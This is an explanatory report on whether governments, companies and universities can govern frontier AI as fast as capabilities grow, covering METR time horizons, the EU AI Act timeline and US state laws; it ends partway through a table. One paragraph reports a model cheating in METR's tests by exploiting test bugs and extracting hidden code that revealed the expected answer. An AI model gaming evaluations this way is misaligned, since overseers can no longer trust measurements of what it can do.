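# Can governments, companies and universities together govern AI as fast as it advances?

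## The question, the institutions and what "keeping pace" means

AI governance is the mix of laws, technical standards, tests, company policies and international agreements meant to steer how artificial intelligence is developed and used. Much of it now concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A general-purpose system handles many kinds of task, from writing software to answering questions about biology. It is built around a model, a very large set of numbers (its parameters, or weights) that the developer adjusts during training until the output is useful. Developers do not program a model's abilities one by one, and they cannot always predict which abilities a new model will have.

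The systems at the frontier also change. Those that were there in early 2025 no longer are, so anyone who writes a rule for "the most capable systems" has to define which systems those are and later update the definition. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that the best systems get noticeably better from one month to the next, while a major law usually needs years of drafting and negotiation before it takes effect.

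This report asks whether governments, companies and universities can together govern AI as fast as it advances. Such coordinated governance consists of rules, tests and commitments for which the three groups depend on one another, within a country or across borders.

### What each group holds

Governments have the legal power to make a company hand over test results, to fine it, or to keep its product off the market. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the law already compels some disclosure, but government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Most governments in advanced economies also lack the technical staff to follow the technology and adapt their rules to it.

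Companies hold the models and the information about them. Private firms produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025, according to figures the panel cites, so they make most of the choices about training data, safeguards and release. Bengio and colleagues point out that outsiders often lack information developers have, including which data went into a model, what safety problems came up during its development and how it performed on internal tests. Leading companies also run more capable systems in-house than they offer the public. Some of this secrecy has good reasons, such as protecting intellectual property or keeping a model secure, but it still leaves regulators without information they need.

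Universities have independent expertise, since their researchers can usually publish unwelcome findings about a product without losing sales. But universities cannot build their own frontier models to check a company's claims, because developing one costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Why rules fall behind

The pacing problem is the tendency of a technology to change faster than the rules meant for it. The legal scholar Gary Marchant gave the problem its standard treatment in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), where he divided it into two parts. First, legislators often write laws as if circumstances will not change. Second, legal institutions have themselves become slower. US agencies must support each new rule with more and more analysis that will survive in court, and legislatures tend to take up a subject briefly, often after a disaster, and then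 leave the resulting statute unchanged for years or decades.

His best example of a frozen assumption comes from food regulation. In 1958 the US Congress banned any food additive that tests found to cause cancer in animals. Scientists then thought carcinogens were rare and could be removed from the diet altogether, but they soon had reason to think that at least half of all chemicals cause some cancer in animals at very high doses. Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts refused to let them, and Congress changed the clause only in 1996, almost four decades after passing it. The problem was the false belief behind the law, rather than any failure to obey or enforce it.

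The European Union ran into a milder version of this problem with its AI Act. Tekla Emborg, in Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023), pointed out that the European Commission's original 2021 proposal did not define general-purpose AI and covered only systems built for specific purposes. ChatGPT came out after that proposal, and negotiators were still arguing over how to treat the most capable models in the last weeks of the talks, at the end of 2023.

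Marchant conceded that slow law has its uses. People plan around stable rules, and a regulator who moves too soon can lock in an inferior technology. In 2011 he thought it was too early to regulate nanotechnology because its risks, direction and even definition were still so uncertain. "Keeping pace" therefore cannot simply mean legislating as early as possible. Marchant saw two general remedies, slowing the technology or speeding up the law, and considered the first highly unlikely for anything with large economic or military value.

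Three decades before him, David Collingridge described a different problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, a society can still redirect it easily, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, attributes the later loss of control to groups that have formed around the technology and want it to continue.

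Frontier AI shows signs of this kind of entrenchment. A small number of models now underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education, and Bengio and colleagues note that repairing a fault after deployment disrupts the operations that rely on the model. Collingridge thought the trap could be escaped. As Genus and Stirling recount, he advised decision-makers to keep several technical options open, to prefer decisions they could later correct, and to avoid depending on a few very large units with specialised, expensive infrastructure. An industry of a handful of firms with enormous data centres seems to do poorly on the last point. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, are harder to judge. They fit Collingridge's advice in that they free users from dependence on a single supplier, but the developer can never recall them, so a decision to release one is very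 hard to correct.

The evidence dilemma is the newest of these ideas and the one AI policy writers now use most directly. As Bengio and colleagues describe it, AI systems gain abilities quickly, but evidence about their risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts early may entrench a measure that is ineffective or harmful, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed. The United Nations panel emphasizes the danger of waiting, because by the time policymakers have the evidence they need for consequential decisions, it may be too late to decide. The panel still calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable", since there are ways to get evidence sooner, such as tracking how systems behave after release and giving trusted outside testers deeper access.

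Some evidence is hard to get before release. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of language models tuned to sound warm or empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as confirming a user's false belief or giving unsafe medical advice. They scored about as well on standard tests as their more reliable counterparts, which suggests that some harms appear only once people use a system.

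Writers sometimes treat these ideas as one. *The Moral Check* (Amin, Zinaida and Ali, 2026), for instance, cites Collingridge and Marchant side by side as sources for a single "pacing problem". The remedies differ, though, so it helps to distinguish the ideas. A parliament that could pass a well-drafted law in a week would have virtually no pacing problem. It would still face the evidence dilemma, because its members might not know what the law should require. It would also face Collingridge's dilemma, because hospitals and banks might have rebuilt their work around the technology before anyone saw a reason to object. If an ordinary, slow parliament instead received perfect test results for every model on the day its training ended, most of the evidence dilemma would disappear, but the pacing problem would remain unchanged. Part of Collingridge's dilemma would remain too, since a technology's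 effects on society depend on what people come to do with it, and no test of a model can settle that in advance.

Waiting also has different consequences in the two accounts. In Collingridge's, a society that waits loses control, because by the time it knows what is wrong, it can't change it without undue expense or difficulty. In the evidence dilemma, waiting may allow the harm to happen even where control would still have been easy.

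### Governance lag and three tests

The natural measure for comparing governance arrangements is governance lag, the time between the appearance of a capability and the day a safeguard for it takes effect. If a model first becomes able to find serious software flaws unaided on 1 March, and a rule restricting access to such models takes effect on 1 December, the lag is nine months. The safeguard need not be a law, so a company's own restriction ends the lag on the day the company applies it.

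The lag has four stages. Someone must notice the capability, which can happen well after it exists, and then tell the people who are able to act. Those people must decide what to do, and the measure they choose must take effect. An arrangement that is quick at one stage can still fail at another. Passing laws faster, for example, doesn't help if nobody has noticed the capability.

Whether a nine-month lag is short or long depends on how quickly the capability spreads to people its first developer does not control, through public release, theft or another developer building the same thing. Nine months is short if the model stays inside one company's laboratory for a year, but long if a competitor publishes an equivalent in June. Comparing the lag with the time the capability takes to spread gives three tests of keeping pace, each more demanding than the one before.

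The warning test is the weakest. Governments pass it if they learn of a dangerous capability before it spreads, even if they have not yet acted on it.

The safeguard test requires a safeguard to be in force before the capability spreads, so the lag must be shorter than the time the capability takes to spread. The test covers only timing, and a safeguard that is in force on time may still be useless. The United Nations panel counted over 40 types of AI governance instrument and found that they rarely measure real-world effectiveness.

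The revision test is the strongest of the three, which requires those in charge of the rules to revise them as fast as the assumptions behind them become outdated. A government has to pass this test repeatedly, whereas with some luck it can pass the other two once, for one capability. The 1958 ban on carcinogenic additives failed the revision test for decades.

A law can pass the warning test but fail the safeguard test. Suppose a country sets a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a model falls under a rule. Any developer that uses more than 100 units must test whether its model can break into the control software of power stations, and send the results to a ministry 60 days before release. A company trains a model with 120 units, and the tests show that it can. The ministry knows two months before any customer can use the model, so the law passes the warning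 test. It also passes the safeguard test if, within those 60 days, the ministry can order the company to restrict access or the power companies can fix the vulnerabilities, but it fails if it only requires a report and nobody acts on it.

In September a second company trains a model with just 40 units, but lets it compute for much longer on each answer. This model can also break into power stations, but the law does not apply to it, and the ministry learns about it from the news after release. The threshold was based on the assumption that dangerous skill takes a lot of computation in training. That was true in March but no longer true by September, and parliament needs two years to amend the figure. The law therefore fails the revision test, even though nobody weakened or disobeyed it. During those two years it will also fail the warning test for every model built the way the second company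 built its own.

Bengio and colleagues report that some current rules use thresholds of this kind, and that these thresholds may become less effective as models use more computation when they answer.

### Why the groups need one another

In the invented case, the ministry's warning in March depended on the company's legal duty to report, its access to its own model, and someone who knew how to design a test that would reveal the skill if it was there. The company might have kept quiet without the duty, and without its cooperation the ministry could have forbidden the release but would have had no particular reason to. Without independent experts, the ministry would have had to take the company's word for the quality of the test. This is roughly the present position, as the United Nations panel observes that the companies under evaluation largely design the safety evaluation methods themselves.

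The same dependence exists between countries. Institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China 35, and those in the rest of the world 13, according to the United Nations panel's report. Most governments therefore write rules for systems built abroad, where their inspectors cannot go. Bengio and colleagues warn that if governments act separately, firms can move to wherever the rules are laxest, and a system can cause harm in countries that had no say in how it was made.

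However, coordination also has drawbacks, including delay. Bengio and colleagues say these include long negotiations between countries with different priorities, less room for each country to experiment with its own rules, and less freedom to adapt them to local conditions. Cooperation can shorten the early stages of the lag because the people who notice a capability tell others sooner, but it can lengthen the later stages because more parties have to agree before a safeguard takes effect, and again whenever it needs revising.

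## How fast AI capabilities are advancing

How long a government can safely take to respond to advances in AI depends on how quickly the leading developers' models gain abilities and how quickly other developers catch up. Researchers have estimated both speeds, although the first became much harder to measure during 2026.

Researchers usually compare AI models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. The scores can be hard to interpret. A model that goes from 60% to 80% on a programming test has clearly improved, but a regulator cannot tell from the two numbers what new things it can do. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, proposed a more intuitive measure called the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025). A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes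 at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

### From timed tasks to a doubling time

METR first times people on tasks that a program can check, mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses estimates.

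METR then gives the model the same tasks, with software that lets it use tools and work in many steps, and runs it six times on each. Models do well on short tasks and worse on long ones, and METR fits a curve to describe how the chance of success falls. If T is the time a task takes a person and H is the model's 50% time horizon, the curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (T/H)^b)

where b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR looks for the H and b that best fit the model's results. When T equals H, the fraction T/H is 1 and the formula gives one half. The 80% horizon is the value of T at which the same curve gives 0.8.

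The 80% horizon is much shorter. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours at a 50% success rate but 70 minutes at 80%, according to METR data reproduced in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released the same month, had horizons of 6.4 hours and 90 minutes. Opus was therefore well ahead at 50% and perhaps slightly behind at 80%, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. An attacker who can try again may care about the 50% horizon, while a hospital would care more about the 80% horizon or an even stricter one.

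These horizons measure task length by how long people take. Models typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model works alone for two hours. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length, rather than being even on each one. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

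The last step is to plot the horizons of successive leading models against their release dates. The growth has been roughly exponential, so it follows the formula

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d)

where H0 is the horizon on some starting date, t is the number of days since then, and d is the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues put d at about seven months for 2019 to 2025, a figure now mainly of historical interest. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the collection from 170 tasks to 228 and found a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023. METR later corrected a mistake in the fit, and by October 2026 the estimate was about 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158, as Metavert reports.

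That interval makes a large difference after a year. A 12-hour horizon that doubles every 129 days, the central estimate, would reach about 85 hours in a year, or roughly two working weeks. With a doubling time of 158 days it would reach about 60 hours, and with 104 days about 137. If a law takes two years to pass, the horizon would double between five and six times in that period on the central estimate.

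### Weaknesses of the method

The measurements are least reliable for the strongest models, which matter most here. In January, METR had 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five of them. Only five tasks in the collection take 16 hours or longer. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached about 17 hours in April.

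In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, revisits her mid-January guess that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. The record was then about five hours. Opus 4.6 came out a few weeks later with an estimated horizon of around 12 hours, and by early March her forecast seemed much too conservative. However, the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which made it difficult to put an upper bound on its ability. The newsletter Understanding AI therefore suggested that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artifact, and quoted METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy."

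Cheating by models is a newer obstacle to measuring their capabilities. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes exploited bugs in the test instead of solving the task. In one case it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon is about 11 hours if the cheating runs count as failures, 71 hours if METR discards them, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

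The doubling time is more certain than the horizon of any one model. ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, posted on the forum LessWrong, while allowing for errors in the human times. A systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. This can happen because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor changes H0 in the formula but not d. The choice of tasks affects the doubling time more. On METR's old collection, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, compared with 131 on the new one, because the estimates for older models fell and those for recent models rose.

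A doubling of the time horizon also does not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models passed through this easier range between GPT-4, at about three and a half minutes, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, at about an hour, so some of the rapid growth since 2023 was probably easier to achieve. But growth did not slow down afterwards. Going from one hour to Opus 4.6's 12 hours took about a year, a doubling roughly every hundred days.

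Perhaps the most serious weakness is that the tasks are cleaner than real work. They are self-contained, and the times recorded for humans to complete them are closer to those of a new hire than to those of someone who knows the project. METR found that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published in November, used much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models lagged where the work required judgment. For example, when METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

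AI models have improved fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, partly because these are the easiest to train for by trial and error. Hacking is close to this kind of task, since an attacker usually knows at once whether a break-in has worked, so the pattern is not very reassuring for regulators worried about hacking.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The formula assumes that the doubling time, d, is constant, but it may be shrinking. METR estimated 89 days when it used only models released since 2024, though the shorter period also makes the estimate noisier. One reason to expect faster progress is that AI companies now use their own models to develop the next ones.

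OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's AI agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that staff gave them and that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded on 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but on only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. Staff chose which tasks to hand over, so part of the increase could come from researchers learning what to delegate. The increase could also understate how much the agents improved, since people tend to try harder tasks as a tool gets better.

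The OpenAI figures can also be used to check METR's trend, and *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the trend fails that check. Ramez Naam extrapolated METR's results to September 2026, using an index that combines many benchmark scores, and got an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the leading models. OpenAI's own estimate for work inside the company is around 12 minutes and Google's is around 9, so the extrapolated horizon is 133 times as long as the first and 177 times as long as the second. The comparison is rough because the 26.7 hours is a reconstruction rather than a METR measurement, and because some of the tasks employees hand over may be impossible for anyone, which would lower the success rate at every length. Still, those two problems seem unlikely to explain a hundredfold gap. Naam seems right that nobody should read a benchmark horizon as the length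 of job a company can safely delegate.

A model can still accelerate research without being able to do a researcher's whole job. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct study of this, because METR had unusually deep access to the company. METR concluded that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. The plausible range is wide, at about 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it said the evidence could help other developers, so outsiders cannot check how METR reached its conclusion.

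If the finding is right, individual researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the arithmetic:

- Capabilities grow through more training computation and through better algorithms. If computation keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
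- Better algorithms require both researchers' labour, L, and computation for experiments, C. In Cotra's simple model the two are equally important, so the rate of improvement is proportional to √(L × C). With C fixed, a two- to threefold increase takes four to nine times as much effective labour.
- Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times.

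Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. This closely matches the estimate, but self-reports are weak evidence, and the estimate would change considerably if experiments mattered more than labour. Controlled measurements are only beginning. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster, using an AI model that METR assigned at random. Those who used Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The study covered a single task with an easily measured goal, and it compared two models rather than comparing a model with no AI.

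Researchers disagree about how far this process can go before shortages of computing power or good ideas limit it. Even a temporary doubling in speed would matter for governance, because institutions would have half as long to respond to the same amount of progress.

### How soon other developers catch up

Usually only one developer has a new capability at first. If people can use the model only through that developer's servers, the developer can vet customers, block certain requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. None of this works for an open-weight model, which users can also retrain until it no longer refuses anything. A safeguard that depends on controlling access therefore lasts only until someone releases an open-weight model with the same capability.

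Sebastian Raschka, a machine learning researcher, estimated the gap between open-weight and closed models in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), using scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind. For cybersecurity alone, the research group Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

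By any of these figures, a nine-month governance lag is too long. Comparable open-weight models would probably have been available for some time before a rule restricting access took effect. The rule would still inconvenience the least skilled attackers, but it could no longer keep the capability from anyone determined to get it.

Governments may have somewhat more time than the published gaps, because developers often have a capability in-house before they release it. Suppose a company discovers a capability on 1 March, releases the model on 1 May, and an open-weight equivalent follows three months later. The government has five months if the company tells it in March, but only three if it learns about the capability at release. Theft of the model's weights could end this period at any time. The published gaps are also averages over many tests, so an open-weight developer that concentrates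 on one dangerous skill may catch up sooner in it.

A government can also use the time to prepare for when access controls stop working. For example, repairing a power station's control software protects the station no matter who has the model.

### The argument that institutions have longer

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, think that charts of AI capabilities make the time available seem shorter than it is. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and people and organizations slowly adopting those products and reorganizing their work around them. A time horizon concerns only the first stage, but most of a technology's effects on society come in the last.

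Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is electricity. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came only when they redesigned the whole factory, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be adopted most slowly where mistakes are most dangerous. They cite a commercial tool for predicting sepsis that looked good in its developer's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Experiences like this make hospitals and their regulators cautious. If AI's large effects take decades, ordinary institutions such as courts, safety agencies and professional bodies have time to adapt, and governments have less reason to take drastic measures based on forecasts.

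*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) defends this view. It explains that "normal" does not mean trivial or predictable, and warns against mistaking a product's availability for its use. Almost a year after OpenAI introduced models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users were using one on a typical day.

The adoption figures for 2026 mostly suggest that AI is changing businesses slowly. Four years after ChatGPT came out, about a quarter of US businesses use AI, and the share is rising only gradually, according to Census Bureau data that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 37% of companies in its survey saw any effect of AI on their operating profit, the same share as before. These figures may still overstate the change, since a company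 can count as a user without reorganizing anything.

But some industries adopt AI much faster than others. More than 60% of computing and publishing firms use AI, according to the same Census data, and AI companies are further ahead still. When OpenAI builds a better research agent, its own staff can start using it without having to persuade a cautious customer or wait for a regulator. Slow adoption elsewhere therefore does little to slow progress inside AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. In a joint article with the *AI 2027* team, whose scenario describes very rapid progress, both sides agreed that governments should watch for a secret, AI-driven surge in capabilities inside a company.

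Slow adoption also gives regulators more time to deal with some risks than others. The number of job losses, unfair credit decisions or faulty diagnoses depends on how many organizations use AI and for what. Regulators can learn from the early adopters before most others follow, so a lag of a year or two may be tolerable. But one capable user is enough to attack a power grid or develop a biological weapon. For those risks, the three- or six-month gap is a better guide to the time available than the share of businesses that use AI.

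Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can contain a capability for long, and would put the main defences outside the model. These could include email filters that catch fraudulent messages, or software whose owners have used AI to find and fix its flaws. This is a good argument against relying on access controls alone. But the organizations that would have to install these defences include hospitals and utilities that adopt new technology slowly. A criminal group has no procurement rules or safety reviews to get through, so in this case slow adoption may help the attacker.

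## How long laws and technical standards take

A new rule on AI goes through several stages before companies have to obey it. Someone proposes a text, legislators negotiate and adopt it, and officials fill in the details it leaves open. Engineers often also write technical standards that describe how a company can show it complies. Enforcement comes last. Each stage adds to the governance lag, and the stages after the vote can take longer than those before it.

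### The EU's AI Act from proposal to enforcement

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The Council, made up of ministers from the member states, and the directly elected Parliament both had to agree on the text. The proposal banned a few uses of AI, set strict requirements for "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants, and left most others alone.

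The Council settled its position in December 2022 and Parliament in June 2023. Their negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023, and both institutions had approved the final text by May 2024. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, 39 months after the proposal.

The original proposal for the EU's AI Act left out general-purpose models, and negotiators added them later. ChatGPT came out only days before the Council settled its position. The Council's text mentioned general-purpose AI but left most of the duties for the Commission to specify later. Parliament then wrote duties for these models into its own version, and in November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace them with self-regulation. The final Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, which requires developers to document how they built them. Developers of the most capable models must also test for serious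 risks, reduce them and report serious incidents.

These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) described Brussels on that day as the world's top AI regulator. The duties began 32 months after ChatGPT's release, and the Commission could not fine a company for ignoring them until 44 months after the release.

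The technical standards have taken longer still. The Act requires a high-risk system to be accurate enough for its purpose, for example, but does not specify how to measure accuracy. The Commission asks two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write "harmonised standards" that supply such details. A company that follows a harmonised standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which means regulators assume it has met the matching part of the law unless they can show otherwise. Following the standard is voluntary, but a company that doesn't must show the regulator in some other way that it complies.

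The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers updated in October 2026, records the delays to these standards. The Commission requested them in May 2023, before negotiators had agreed on the law, and set a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first standard came out in October 2026, 41 months after the request. It is EN 18286:2026, on quality management, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. The other standards for high-risk systems were still unfinished. The Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models and pointed companies to a code of practice instead.

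Outsiders also find it hard to follow how the standards bodies work. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). More openness would probably not speed up the work.

The missing standards were the main reason the EU postponed part of the Act. Companies were due to comply with the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026, and without standards many could not tell what compliance meant. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament approved them on 16 June 2026 in a resolution, the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and the Council followed on 29 June. The law firm Cooley reports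 that the amendments entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. The main dates are now:

- 2 August 2026 for enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models, which the EU did not postpone.
- 2 December 2026 for a new ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.
- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education or policing. This is 16 months later than planned.
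- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI inside products such as toys and medical devices, a year later than planned.

The Omnibus took just over eight months to go from proposal to entry into force, so the EU can revise a major law fairly quickly when a deadline is close. But most of the revision extended deadlines, which is easier to agree on than a new duty such as the ban on sexual images, which it also added.

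Enforcement against frontier developers has only begun. In November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It asked how many there had been, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed afterwards. Several civil society groups and researchers urged EU leaders to follow up, if necessary, with the Act's stronger powers, which include model evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs people who can check those declarations.

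### Three American states

California's SB 53 took effect about a year after it was introduced. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) dates the bill's introduction to 7 January 2025. The governor signed it on 29 September, and its duties began on 1 January 2026. The law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, which explain how they test for and manage severe risks, and to report critical incidents within 15 days.

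That year doesn't include a failed first attempt, SB 1047, a stricter bill that the sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, introduced in February 2024. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened an expert group, which published its final report in June 2025. SB 53 began largely as a whistleblower protection bill, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, and Wiener widened it to follow the group's recommendations. California needed 23 months counting from the introduction of SB 1047, or less than six counting from the month after the report.

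New York's RAISE Act will have taken 22 months to go from introduction to taking effect. Legislators introduced it on 5 March 2025, according to the encyclopedia entry *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, and passed it that June. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, on condition that the legislature rewrite it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Hochul signed the amendments, which brought the law close to California's, on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers will then have 72 hours to report a critical incident.

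Illinois was the fastest. Its bill, SB 315, dates from January 2025, but Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) including cybersecurity regulation* explains that the original text only made technical changes to a law on predatory loans. Legislators later replaced that text. A fairer starting point is 3 February 2026, when the same senator filed a separate bill with the new law's name, as FastDemocracy's *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026) shows. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records that the senator filed the first amendment to SB 315 on 11 May, the Senate passed the bill on 21 May by 52 votes to 5, and the House passed it six days later by 110 to 0. The governor signed it on 6 July.

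The Illinois law's first duties begin on 1 January 2027. Illinois is the first state to require an annual independent audit, but that duty starts only in 2028 (DLA Piper, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the same date for the duty to adopt a safety framework.

Copying seems to explain much of this speed. Illinois legislators could start from a text that two other states had already debated and that developers were preparing to follow. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three laws "substantially harmonized". Coordinating this way shortens the lag without a treaty or a joint institution. It works less well for new requirements, such as the audits that Illinois added, which companies have an extra year to prepare for.

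### The federal government and China

The states acted despite federal opposition. In December 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). Levi, Ridgway and colleagues report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that the administration also strongly opposed state laws like the one Illinois passed.

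Congress has not set such a standard. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones, and each would leave stronger state laws in place. Beyond that they differ:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
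- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm others. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of these measures would start 18 months after the law passed.

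Democrats won both houses in the November midterm elections and take control in January 2027, which makes a federal AI law more likely. It would still need Trump's signature, or two thirds of both houses to override a veto, and Trump's position has changed several times. On 14 September he dismissed fears that AI could destroy humanity (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, September 2026). Three weeks later he announced a federal AI task force. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, November 2026). By 19 November he was telling foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, November 2026). Companies can learn very little from these statements about which federal rules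 will apply to them in 2028.

China can act much faster because its agencies issue binding rules without a vote in the legislature. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023. The final version, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), took effect on 15 August, four months after the draft and less than nine months after ChatGPT came out. The agency took comments on the draft, and the final rules were milder. However, they deal mainly with what public chatbots may say and how providers handle data, so their timeline is not directly comparable with that of the EU's rules on severe risks.

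A general AI law has been slower even in China. The government put one on its legislative agenda in 2023. In November 2026 its economic planning agency was still promising to speed up AI legislation and to set safety standards covering an AI system's whole life, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (November 2026).

### Counting the delay in doublings

The last column of the table compares these durations with AI progress by showing about how many times the time horizon doubles during each process. Each figure is the duration in months divided by the doubling time, rounded. The latest estimate of the doubling time is 129 days, or about 4.24 months.

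| Rule | Start | Final approval | Duties begin | Months from start | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2025 | 51 | 12 |
| EU AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems | April 2021 | May 2024 | December 2027 | 79 | 19 |
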